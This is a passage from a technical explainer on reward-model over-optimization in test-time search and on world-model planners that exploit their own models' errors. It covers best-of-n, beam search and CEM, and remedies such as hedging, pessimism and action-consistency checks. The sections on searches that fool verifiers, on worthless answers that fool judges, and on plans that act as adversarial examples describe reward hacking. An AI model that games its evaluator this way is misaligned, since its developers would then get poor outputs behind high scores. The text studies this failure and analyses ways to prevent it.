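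In these worst cases, the errors fall on outputs that the policy rarely writes. Reward models plausibly have such errors, since their training data contains few unusual outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used an open reward model to select one. Going from the best number of samples to 512 lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 71.5% on school arithmetic, from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500 (competition problems), and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). Independent, normally distributed errors could not produce declines like these.

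### The measured rise and fall

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their arithmetic system improved with up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem, then got worse with more. In discussing the decline, they mentioned solutions that fool the verifier.

Gao and colleagues turned this into a systematic measurement in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true standard. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then searched against the small models and recorded what the large one gave the winners. As the search got stronger, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

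R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α and β depend on the evaluator. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. KL grows slowly with n, so the decline is slow too. If quality peaked at 32 samples (2.5 nats), then by the formula it would return to the single-sample level only at about 60,000 (10 nats). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using at most 1,000 samples and then confirmed its prediction at 60,000.

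Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from the search but didn't over-optimize more, and its quality peaked at almost the same KL. The experiments used GPT-3-generation models and an artificial standard of quality, so the shape of the curve is more likely to carry over than the numbers.

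According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, this curve can take only four shapes: as n grows, true quality rises, falls, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose that outputs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of score are good, those from there to the 99.99th are bad, those above are good again, and everything below the 90th is bad. Best-of-n then picks a good output 9% of the time with one sample, 71% with 25, about 10% with 1,000, and almost always with 100,000. The theorem does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. In practice, a decline at 1,000 samples is good evidence that the evaluator overrates some outputs, but it doesn't rule out a recovery with more samples.

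### One right candidate among many wrong ones

Adding candidates can also hurt without any unusual evaluator errors, if all the added candidates are wrong. Suppose a coding agent is looking for the one line that causes a bug, and an evaluator scores each candidate line. If the bug is already among the first 8 candidates, extending the list to 91 adds 83 wrong lines.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyze this case. One candidate is better than the others by Δ, the other n − 1 are equally bad, and every score has an independent normal error with the same standard deviation σ. The chance that a single error exceeds tσ is roughly exp(−t²/2). The expected number of wrong candidates with an error that large is therefore (n − 1)·exp(−t²/2), which drops to 1 when t = √(2 log(n − 1)). So the best-scoring wrong candidate is overrated by about

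σ√(2 log(n − 1))

The right candidate has only one draw, and its error averages zero. Its lead is gone when this overrating equals Δ, and solving for n gives

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The last two columns show the chance that the right candidate scores highest in a pool of that size and the chance of picking it at random.

| Δ/σ | n̂ | Right candidate scores highest | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
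| 2 | 8 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 91 | 69% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2,982 | 67% | 0.03% |

Because Δ/σ is squared inside an exponential, a small improvement in the evaluator allows a much larger pool. With Δ/σ = 2, extending the list from 8 lines to 91 cuts the chance of finding the bug from 71% to about a third. With Δ/σ = 3, the chance at 91 lines would still be 69%.

In Dalal and colleagues' model, choosing by score always beats choosing at random from the same pool, because even beyond n̂ the right candidate has a higher expected score than any particular wrong one. The model therefore doesn't support their interpretation of n̂ as the size beyond which search should do worse than taking a single sample. The approximation also exaggerates the overrating in small pools. With Δ/σ = 2, the right candidate's expected score stays above that of the highest-scored wrong one until the pool reaches about 28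 candidates.

The assumption of exactly one right candidate matters even more. A policy that is right 30% of the time gives about 27 right answers in 91 samples rather than one. If all the errors are normally distributed with the same spread, a higher score always means a higher chance of being right, and accuracy keeps rising with n. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that extra right candidates only help and call their threshold a conservative lower bound. The threshold fits a fixed set of options with one good choice much better than it fits best-of-n.

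The experiments used beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with three policies of 7 to 8 billion weights. At width k, the search extends each of k partial solutions in k ways and keeps the k highest-scoring of the k² results. The scores came from either the policy's confidence in its own text or a process reward model, which estimates whether the latest step is correct.

| Policy | Confidence, width 1 → 4 | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
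|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The same search helped with one scorer but made no difference or did harm with the other. The two declines are 5.4 and 3.9 points, with standard errors of 3.4 and 2.7 points on the lower figures, so chance could explain them. Individual decisions show the problem more clearly. In one biology problem, the search dropped a correct path for an incorrect one whose score was better by 0.009. The search often had to choose between close scores. In 44% of the 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two differed by less than 0.1.

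The results fit the idea that scorer quality determines how wide a search can usefully be. They don't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, and because accuracy with the process reward model was highest at width 4, the largest width they tried.

### Selecting at every step

Stepwise search applies selection repeatedly, so its limits multiply. If each of k steps keeps the best of n continuations, the search can raise an output's probability by up to nᵏ while scoring only nk candidates. Consider two ways to spend 1,000 scores:

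| | 1,000 parallel samples | Ten rounds of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible multiplier | 1,000 | 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ |
| Largest possible KL | 5.9 nats | 36 nats |

Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time. A single attempt has a one in ten billion chance of getting every step right, so 1,000 parallel attempts have about a one in ten million chance of including a correct solution. If the policy instead samples 100 candidates for each step and a perfect scorer picks which one to continue from, it would reach the solution 99.97% of the time. This may also take less compute, since each candidate is only a tenth of a solution.

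A wrong solution made of ten overrated steps becomes just as easy to reach. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to its reliability under stepwise search, which can quickly reach outputs that nobody would see in a million samples. These are upper limits, however, and a search approaches them only when every step of an output ranks near the top. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different search methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning moved much farther than best-of-n for the same gain, because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the score.

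*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes how errors build up over the steps of a search. A partial solution is viable if it can still lead to the right answer. A search that keeps only one partial solution fails at a step when some non-viable continuation scores above all the viable ones. Sampling more candidates makes the policy more likely to produce a viable continuation, but it also makes the evaluator more likely to greatly overrate a non-viable one. With a weak policy, most of the added candidates are non-viable.

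A search that has dropped every viable partial solution can't recover, so the chances of surviving each step multiply. If every step carries at least a 5% risk of dropping them all, the search still has a viable solution after 20 steps at most 36% of the time. Keeping w partial solutions at each step reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the viable ones are all dropped only when at least w non-viable ones outscore them at the same step.

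In Joo and Klabjan's experiments, selecting at each step with a process reward model wasn't reliably better than using the same model to select among finished solutions. With a budget of 16 and a small Qwen policy on MATH-500, beam search solved 72.4% and best-of-n 75.2%. With a budget of 64 and a Phi policy, beam search was slightly ahead, at 66.4% against 65.8%. Joo and Klabjan also cite a 2025 study by Cinquin and colleagues in which tree search guided by a process reward model did worse than best-of-n, by a margin that grew with depth. Dalal and colleagues compared beam search only with unselected samples, so their gains don't show that selecting at every step was better than selecting once at the end.

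*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of samples a modified beam search needs to keep the right solution grows only polynomially with the solution's length, while best-of-n can need exponentially many. Before ranking continuations, the modified search discards those the policy rarely produces. This is the same advantage as in the ten-step example, with two important qualifications.

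The search in the proof ranks partial solutions by their probability under the policy and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished ones. The proof also assumes that the right partial solution is more probable than any other of the same length. The right complete solution is therefore the policy's most probable output, so the search doesn't need the reward model. He and colleagues also prove a version without it.

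More search also doesn't reduce the reward model's contribution to the loss. In the bound, this contribution is 2√(C̄ε²), where 1/C̄ is the probability that the policy writes the whole right solution in one attempt. In the ten-step example C̄ is 10¹⁰, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about five in a million. He and colleagues show that the loss is of this order for some problems. They prove that beam search can find good outputs with much less computation, but not that an imperfect evaluator will identify them.

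Deeper search can make decisions worse even when the evaluator has no errors. In the 1980s, researchers found artificial board games in which looking more moves ahead led to worse moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, prove a similar result for the most popular form of Monte Carlo tree search, in games where any wrong move turns a winning position into a losing one. If the search spreads its effort too evenly, it averages over so many later positions that good and bad first moves end up with nearly the same value, even when the evaluator gives the true value of every position visited. Developers could test whether an evaluator's errors are causing a decline by repeating the search on problems where they know the true quality of each output and using that quality in place of the score.

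### Remedies that leave the evaluator as it is

Besides retraining an evaluator or combining several, developers can use an existing evaluator's scores more carefully. The simplest way is to stop sampling early. Developers measure true quality on labelled problems and use the number of samples at which it peaks. In the example with one overrated output in 1,000, that number is 16 on the easier task. If overrated outputs were a hundred times rarer, the peak would move only to 29, and stopping at 16 would still give over 99% success. Stopping early on easy tasks therefore loses little, even if the developer misjudges how common overrated outputs are. On the harder task, 16 samples would give only 15% success.

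The right stopping point also varies by prompt, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know in advance. Dalal and colleagues suggest two checks that take little compute: comparing width 2 with width 1 in a trial, and measuring how often the top scores nearly tie.

#### Hedging

Hedging means giving lower-scoring candidates some chance of selection. In soft best-of-n, the agent draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the earlier cookie problem, a wrong solution scored 0.93 and a right one 0.90. If those are the only two candidates, best-of-n always submits the wrong one, while soft best-of-n with λ = 10 submits it 57% of the time. At the same λ, soft best-of-n picks the higher-scoring of two candidates 73% of the time when their scores differ by 0.1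 and over 99% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

Khalaf and colleagues tune λ, or n itself, with a method called HedgeTune. It uses a sample of outputs with both their scores and their true quality to find the setting at which a little more selection would no longer raise average quality. In one test, they made an evaluator misleading only for its top-scoring 5% of outputs. With about 50 or more samples, tuned hedging gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. If the evaluator is misleading at every score, the best setting is λ = 0, which ignores the evaluator. The method needs true quality only once, for calibration, but it assumes that average quality has a single peak, which isn't always true.

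#### Pessimism

Pessimistic methods avoid outputs whose high scores rest on little evidence. Huang and colleagues' algorithm never selects outputs below a certain score, and it multiplies the probability of each output above that threshold by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds it. A parameter β caps this factor. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, no output becomes more than 20 times as likely, whether the agent draws 100 samples or a million. Extra samples then make the selection more accurate without making it favor high scores more strongly. The guaranteed level of quality doesn't fall as the number of samples grows, and with the right β it matches the best that any method can guarantee. Choosing that β requires knowing the evaluator's error, so developers still have to tune it.

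Joo and Klabjan apply a similar idea to stepwise search. They assume that an evaluator makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, so it may overrate a whole group of near-copies. Their method keeps the set with the highest total score minus a penalty for similarity. Four identical partial solutions incur twice the penalty of four unrelated ones. The method had the best or equal-best accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons and added less than 1% to the running time. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search, but these gains are relative and come mostly from two competition sets of 30 problems each. On MATH-500, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

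Yu and colleagues argue that limiting how far the whole distribution can move is too cautious, because it penalizes good unusual answers along with bad ones. Instead, they lower the scores of individual outputs. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. On school arithmetic, this raised the best accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%. At 512 samples, accuracy was still 81.1%, compared with 71.5% without the penalty.

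The small network had trained only on arithmetic, but the penalty also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, where accuracy at 512 samples was 11.0% with it and 1.7% without it. Ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer, the one with the smallest penalty, raised accuracy further, to 22.1%.

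## Can an agent's plan be an adversarial example of its own world model?

A plan can be an adversarial example in the full sense. The input is a sequence of actions, the network is a world model that wrongly predicts the actions will reach the goal, and carrying them out shows their true outcome. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) found many such plans in published world models, using ordinary planners that compute no gradients and optimize only for reaching the goal.

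### How a planner searches a world model

In these experiments, an encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network, the predictor, uses the latent state and the next few actions to predict the state that follows. Feeding each output back into the predictor extends the prediction further ahead. In Tian and colleagues' main experiments, each prediction covers a block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks, or 25 actions.

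The encoder also converts an image of the goal into a latent state. A plan's predicted cost is essentially the distance between its last predicted state and the goal state. Its true cost is the same measure applied to the image a simulator produces after carrying out the plan. The score is the negative of the predicted cost, so the evaluator error is the true cost minus the predicted cost.

The planner searches for a low predicted cost with the cross-entropy method (CEM):

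1. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, which is broad at first.
2. Use the world model to calculate the predicted cost of each sequence.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Refit the distribution, so that its mean and spread match those of the 30.
5. Repeat for 30 rounds, then return the final mean as the plan.

Suppose the plan's first action is a sideways step, drawn with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the first round. If that step averages 0.8 among the 30 survivors, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the next round draws it from around 0.8.

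CEM sees only predicted costs and uses them to choose its next candidates, so it has the form of a query attack. It also puts far more pressure on the evaluator. With the same 9,000 predictions, best-of-n can make a sequence at most 9,000 times as likely, while keeping the best tenth for 30 rounds can make it up to about 10³⁰ times as likely. (The second figure is rough, because the refitted distribution only approximates the survivors.)

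### Earlier cases

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy inside a learned copy of a video game. Monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An evolutionary search adjusted the policy without gradients. In early runs, the search found ways of moving that stopped the copy's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but neither trick works in the real game.

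They could also vary how random the copy's predictions were. With very little randomness, policies survived 2,086 steps in the copy but only 193 in the game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. At that setting the monsters in the copy never fired whatever the player did, so policies could do well there without a clever search. With more randomness the copy was harder to exploit, and the best policy survived 918 steps in the copy and 1,092 in the game.

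*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model" (forward model is another term for world model). In one test, a gradient planner had to raise a chemical reactor's output by adjusting three valves. It changed the valve settings abruptly, the reactor behaved very differently from what the model had predicted, and the pressure exceeded its safe limit. Planners also exploited the model on Half-cheetah, a running task, but not on Cartpole, a simple balancing task with fewer joints to control. On Half-cheetah, a gradient planner exploited the model much more than CEM did.

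CEM can also severely exploit a model's errors. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) shows CEM plans in which a humanoid floats in midair and a ball passes through the top of a cup. The paper also found that training a model to predict further ahead kept lowering its average error, even after planning with it had begun to get worse on some tasks.

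Even so, CEM kept a reputation for coping well with model errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference between true and predicted cost on the PointMaze navigation task. The difference grew steadily during gradient planning but stayed close to zero with CEM. Tian and colleagues also found no harm from CEM on PointMaze, but they tested other tasks too.

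### How longer searches lose solved problems

Tian and colleagues ran CEM as usual, but after every round they carried out its current plan in a simulator from the same starting point. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30. Doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered it to 0.28. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, while the true cost began to rise after round 11. This over-optimization was milder on two other tasks, with success falling from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

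They also compared 50 candidates from the same round on Wall. At round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did. In the simplest model of best-of-n, with normally distributed quality and errors, this fraction is constant and more search always helps. Here it shrank as the search went on. At an average of 44%, selecting for low predicted cost still tends to pick better plans, but the fraction was probably negative on some problems, where further search would make the plans worse.

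They compared planners by their adversarial rate. Among the problems that the plan from at least one round solves, this is the share that the final plan fails. They measured it for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages all the candidates and gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs.

| Task | World model | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
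|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
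| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost 14% or more of the problems they had solved. These rates overstate the harm from searching longer, because they count a problem as solved if any round solved it, even by luck. With CEM and DINO-WM on Wall, the planner solved 122 problems in at least one round, but only 83 in its best round and 58 in its last. Stopping at the best round would have saved 25 problems, not 64. On Cube, it would have saved about 9 of the 25 problems lost.

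Planning outcomes can also vary a lot by chance. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a gradient planner three times on the same 50 maze tasks with the same world model. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, and nearly half the tasks were solved in some runs but not others. The falling success and rising true cost on Wall are therefore better evidence of exploitation than the adversarial rate alone.

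### Limiting what the planner can try

A planner normally has less freedom than an attacker who can change any pixel, because it can change only the actions. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026), Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues tested a gradient search that could also adjust the states given to the world model. A tiny adjustment made the model predict the goal as the very next state, even from far away. They compare this to image classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Gradients for the actions behaved better, so their planner uses those and blocks the gradients that pass through the state inputs.

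Restricting the actions further seems an obvious remedy, because some failed plans on Wall used larger actions than any in the training data. Tian and colleagues clipped every sampled action to the range of that data:

| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, CEM | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Success, with clipping | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Adversarial rate, CEM | 52% | 16% | 7% |
| Adversarial rate, with clipping | 37% | 16% | 1% |

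On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range to begin with. The failed plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly, and no limit on single actions can exclude such sequences. On TwoRoom, clipping nearly eliminated the lost problems but lowered the success rate, because the planner solved fewer problems in the first place.

The search can also start from plausible plans. *CriticJEPA* trains a separate network on recorded movements to propose plans for reaching a given goal, and uses the world model to choose among them. Across three world models, this method solved 78.7% of maze tasks, compared with 67.6% for the gradient planner. Adding five small gradient steps to each proposal, with a penalty for moving far from it, raised success to 89.1%. More steps didn't help. In a test with one of the models, success rose from 84.0% with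 no steps to 94.7% with two, but fell to 90.7% with twenty.

In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues took eight plans from each source and compared the world model's ranking of them with the true one. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation was 0.41 for recorded action sequences, 0.28 for the proposals and −0.03 for the results of eight gradient searches. The last figure may be low partly because the eight results were so similar, since near-equal plans are hard to rank even for a decent evaluator. Still, the plan that the model picked from the gradient searches ended nearer the goal, on average, than the one it picked from the recorded sequences.

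*Back on Track* (2026) describes a robot planner that stays near known behavior by sampling actions around those of a trained policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the world model but doesn't eliminate it.

### Why the predictions look normal

Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores based on the world model's own output could detect bad plans. On problems that an earlier round had solved, they compared later plans that failed with later plans that still worked. For each score, they measured the chance that it marks a randomly chosen failed plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

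| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The search explains these results, because it selects every final plan for a predicted end that looks like the goal. A plan that really reaches the goal and one that ends behind a wall can therefore have nearly identical predicted ends, so a score calculated from the predictions can barely distinguish them. For 95% of the failed plans on Cube and all but one on Wall, the predicted end was also as close to the training data as a real image would be. Scores based on the actions did slightly better on Wall, reaching 0.63, but did no better than 0.56 on Cube.

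Penalizing unfamiliar predictions can therefore catch predictions that differ from the training data, like the floating humanoid, but it can't catch predictions that resemble the training data but are wrong for the planned actions.

#### Wrong labels on Wall

Much of the trouble on Wall came from an error in the training data. For every unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images, but its stored position changes by only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts only half of the true change in position. Moving the agent 10 units takes actions that sum to 5, but a planner that scores plans by predicted position alone would choose actions that sum to 10, which would move the agent 20 units. CEM found plans with oversized actions like these.

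The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because that data contained the same wrong labels. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels left the success rate at 0.42 on a set of 50 problems, so the gain came from the correction rather than the extra training.

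The highest rates in the table therefore don't measure a weakness that all world models share. Four of the seven badly affected combinations are on Wall. JEPA-WM also learned Wall from data published with DINO-WM, so the same faulty labels may explain its losses there. But the labels don't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher.

### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues fix the planner by checking whether a plan's actions fit its predicted states. They train a small network on real pairs of consecutive states to infer which actions led from one to the other. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes any difference between these and the planned actions.

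*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already added such a penalty to planning and reported improvements with four world models on six tasks. Its method tries to recover the planned action at every predicted step, which is impossible when one predicted step covers a block of five actions. Moves of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 take an agent to the same place as moves of 3, 0, 2, 0 and 0, so only their sum can be recovered from the states before and after the block. On TwoRoom, the network of Tian and colleagues predicted these sums almost perfectly but predicted single actions no better than always guessing the average action would.

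Their check therefore compares only the sums:

r = average over blocks of (sum read from the predicted states − planned sum)²

new cost = predicted cost + λr

If a block's planned actions sum to 10, but its predicted states show a movement that normally takes a sum of 5, the block contributes 25 to the average. In each round, the planner sets λ so that the penalty and the predicted cost vary by similar amounts across the candidates. The planner can avoid a bad plan even if the penalty alone wouldn't identify it as bad. If a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a good one 0.3, the planner chooses the good plan as long as the penalty adds over 0.2 more to the bad plan's total than to the good plan's.

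A similar check isn't possible for an image classifier, because countless different pictures share the label "panda" and the label isn't enough to work out what a picture contained. A world model predicts a series of states, and where actions have regular effects, a good deal about the actions can be inferred from those states. In a bad plan, the actions and the predicted states can each look normal but not match each other.

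The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. The table gives success rates without replanning.

| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, best round | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| CEM, 30 rounds | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM with the check, 30 rounds | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CEM, 60 rounds | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| CEM with the check, 60 rounds | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

On Wall and Cube, the check did much better than stopping CEM at its best round, so it also led the search to good plans that CEM alone hadn't found. It beat a penalty for disagreement among five predictors, which reached 0.61 on Wall. If all five learned from the wrong position labels, they would share the resulting error and the penalty would miss it. Success rose in all seven badly affected combinations, though two of the gains could be due to chance. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from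 0.56 to 0.94. One of the smallest was on Reacher, from 0.37 to 0.41, where actions are forces on joints and their effects don't simply add up over a block.

The planner now searches against two learned networks, and the second one also makes errors. Boney and colleagues noted that any network added to restrain a planner may have weaknesses that the planner can exploit. The results on Wall fit this concern, since doubling the number of rounds with the check in place lowered the success rate from 0.76 to 0.65.

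*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way such a check could fail. The predictor receives the planned action as an input, so its output may encode the action in a form that never occurs in real states. A network trained on predicted states could then recover the action perfectly even when the prediction was wrong. Training the network on real states, as Tian and colleagues do, guards against this.

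### What replanning corrects

Agents rarely have to carry out a whole plan without observing the results along the way. In model predictive control, an agent plans, carries out some of the actions, observes where it is, and plans again from there. Mistakes in the old prediction of the agent's position don't carry over to the new plan. For example, if the agent has ended up on the wrong side of a wall, the next search starts from that side.

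In tests by Tian and colleagues, replanning raised CEM's success rate from 64% to 70% on Cube and from 77% to 85% on TwoRoom. On Wall, the first search solved 54% of the problems and a second plan brought the total to 88%, but the standard procedure for that task also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate. Adding the check to replanning raised success to 81% on Cube but made little difference on the other two tasks.

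Replanning corrects the starting point of the next search but leaves the world model's errors in place. The next search can find the same error or a new one. Replanning also can't undo harm that has happened, such as excess pressure in a reactor. Benchmarks that report only success with replanning can therefore hide how often a single search goes wrong.

Replanning may even make the planner exploit the evaluator's errors more. Boney and colleagues think it does, because a planner often starts each new search from its previous solution and so spends more rounds optimizing each action than a single search would. On Half-cheetah with replanning, their gradient planner failed completely until they added a penalty for unfamiliar movements.

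Liu and colleagues measured how much each search helps over the short stretch before an agent replans. Across 720 such stretches, gradient planning cut the true distance to the current target from 25.3 to 23.0 in its first 10 steps. After 90 steps the predicted distance had kept falling but the true distance was 23.4, so most of the extra search increased the evaluator's error without bringing the agent closer.

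### Where longer searches did little harm

Six of the 13 combinations lost at most 8% of their solved problems. The choice of planner and world model doesn't fully explain the losses, because CEM with DINO-WM lost 52% on Wall and nothing on PushT (pushing a block into position) or PointMaze. A planner can still find good plans with a model that is wrong in many places, as long as the search doesn't reach those places or the errors are small compared with the real differences between plans. Boney and colleagues saw this on Cartpole, where the model was accurate after a few episodes and the planner stayed close to familiar movements.

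A world model's average accuracy doesn't reliably show which planners are safe. When Tian and colleagues corrected some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model, its prediction error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. The zeros in the table are also uncertain, because with no losses among 46 solved problems, the true rate could still be about 6%.

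Applying the check everywhere isn't a safe default. It brought no significant gain in any of the six combinations, and measured success fell in five of them. The largest drop was from 0.67 to 0.52, with JEPA-WM on PushT.

Results on one task therefore don't show whether a planner will exploit its world model on another. All 13 combinations involve short movements in simulation, so their rates are weak evidence of how often an agent planning in text would have the same problem. Tian and colleagues suggest testing each planner on about 50 problems by carrying out its plan after every round. This is easy in a simulator, but without one, it means carrying out the bad plans in the real world.

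## Does searching over fluent outputs, rather than perturbed inputs, protect the evaluator?

An attacker who can set every pixel can create images that no camera would produce. An agent has less freedom because its candidate outputs come from a policy trained on human-written text, so they are nearly always readable and on topic. This might protect the evaluator for two reasons.

One reason that searching over fluent outputs may protect the evaluator is that the policy hardly ever writes the strange inputs that attacks find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from a small language model. They looked for 14 kinds of worthless answer known to fool judges, including lone symbols, gibberish and bare claims that the answer is correct. They found 19 such answers, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, an agent that draws 16 candidates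 has a 0.17% chance of getting at least one.

The other reason is that the answers in a search differ in true quality, so a higher score may come from a better answer. If good answers are easier to find than overrated ones, the search will mostly find good answers.

Both reasons assume that the evaluator makes its large errors mainly on texts the policy wouldn't write. This is hard to check for text, but researchers have tested the same assumption on images, where a program can generate realistic examples and compute their correct labels.

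### Attacks confined to realistic images

A picture of 60 × 60 pixels has 3,600 values, and almost every way of setting them gives meaningless static. Realistic pictures vary in far fewer ways. Gradually changing the slant, thickness or width of a handwritten 5 traces a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures, which researchers call the data manifold. An attack that changes individual pixels can leave this surface in thousands of directions.

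Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the direction in which attacks move a picture relative to the manifold. They used a program to rotate and stretch letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew that the manifold was exactly the set of pictures the program could draw. For each attacked picture, they found the nearest picture on the manifold. It was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the picture almost straight off the manifold.

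Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested attacks that have to stay on the manifold. Each picture shows a curve, and the classifier predicts whether the curve crosses itself. A program generates the curve from 1,200 numbers, draws it, and computes the correct label from it, so the researchers could recompute the label after an attack instead of assuming it hadn't changed.

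Their classifier learned from 66 million pictures and got 98.75% of new ones right. A gradient attack on the pixels, very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. They then attacked the 1,200 numbers instead, so that every altered picture was one the program could have drawn. The most damaging of the nine attack sizes they tried cut accuracy only to 94.8%.

Making the confined attack larger strengthened it only up to a point. As the numbers moved farther, the curve often gained or lost a crossing, which changed the correct answer, so a classifier that changed its answer was right. Some curves also became easier to classify. This supports the second reason for optimism, since a search that changes the substance of an input can arrive at one the evaluator judges correctly.

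Most of the remaining errors were hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated each picture's difficulty by how little its 1,200 numbers had to change before the correct label changed. About 6% of ordinary pictures were within the smallest distance they tested, compared with 53% of the pictures the classifier got wrong without any attack. Errors from the confined attack were typically farther from the true boundary than those errors, but closer than ordinary pictures. If an evaluator confuses only answers of nearly equal quality, a search that exploits the confusion does little harm.

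This test favored the classifier, however. It trained on 66 million pictures with exact labels, and the same program made both the training pictures and the attacked ones. With about 33,000 training pictures, accuracy without an attack was only 89.35%. An agent's evaluator usually learns from fewer and noisier labels, often for outputs that a different policy wrote.

Stutz and colleagues also found errors on the manifold, though these were much harder to find than errors off it. Training on more pictures reduced both a classifier's ordinary error rate and the success of attacks confined to the manifold, but made almost no difference to unconfined attacks. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization, which means being right about new examples of the usual kind. If the same holds for text, improving an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary outputs will protect it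 from a search that stays among them, but will do little against a search that leaves them.

#### Searching a generator for mistakes

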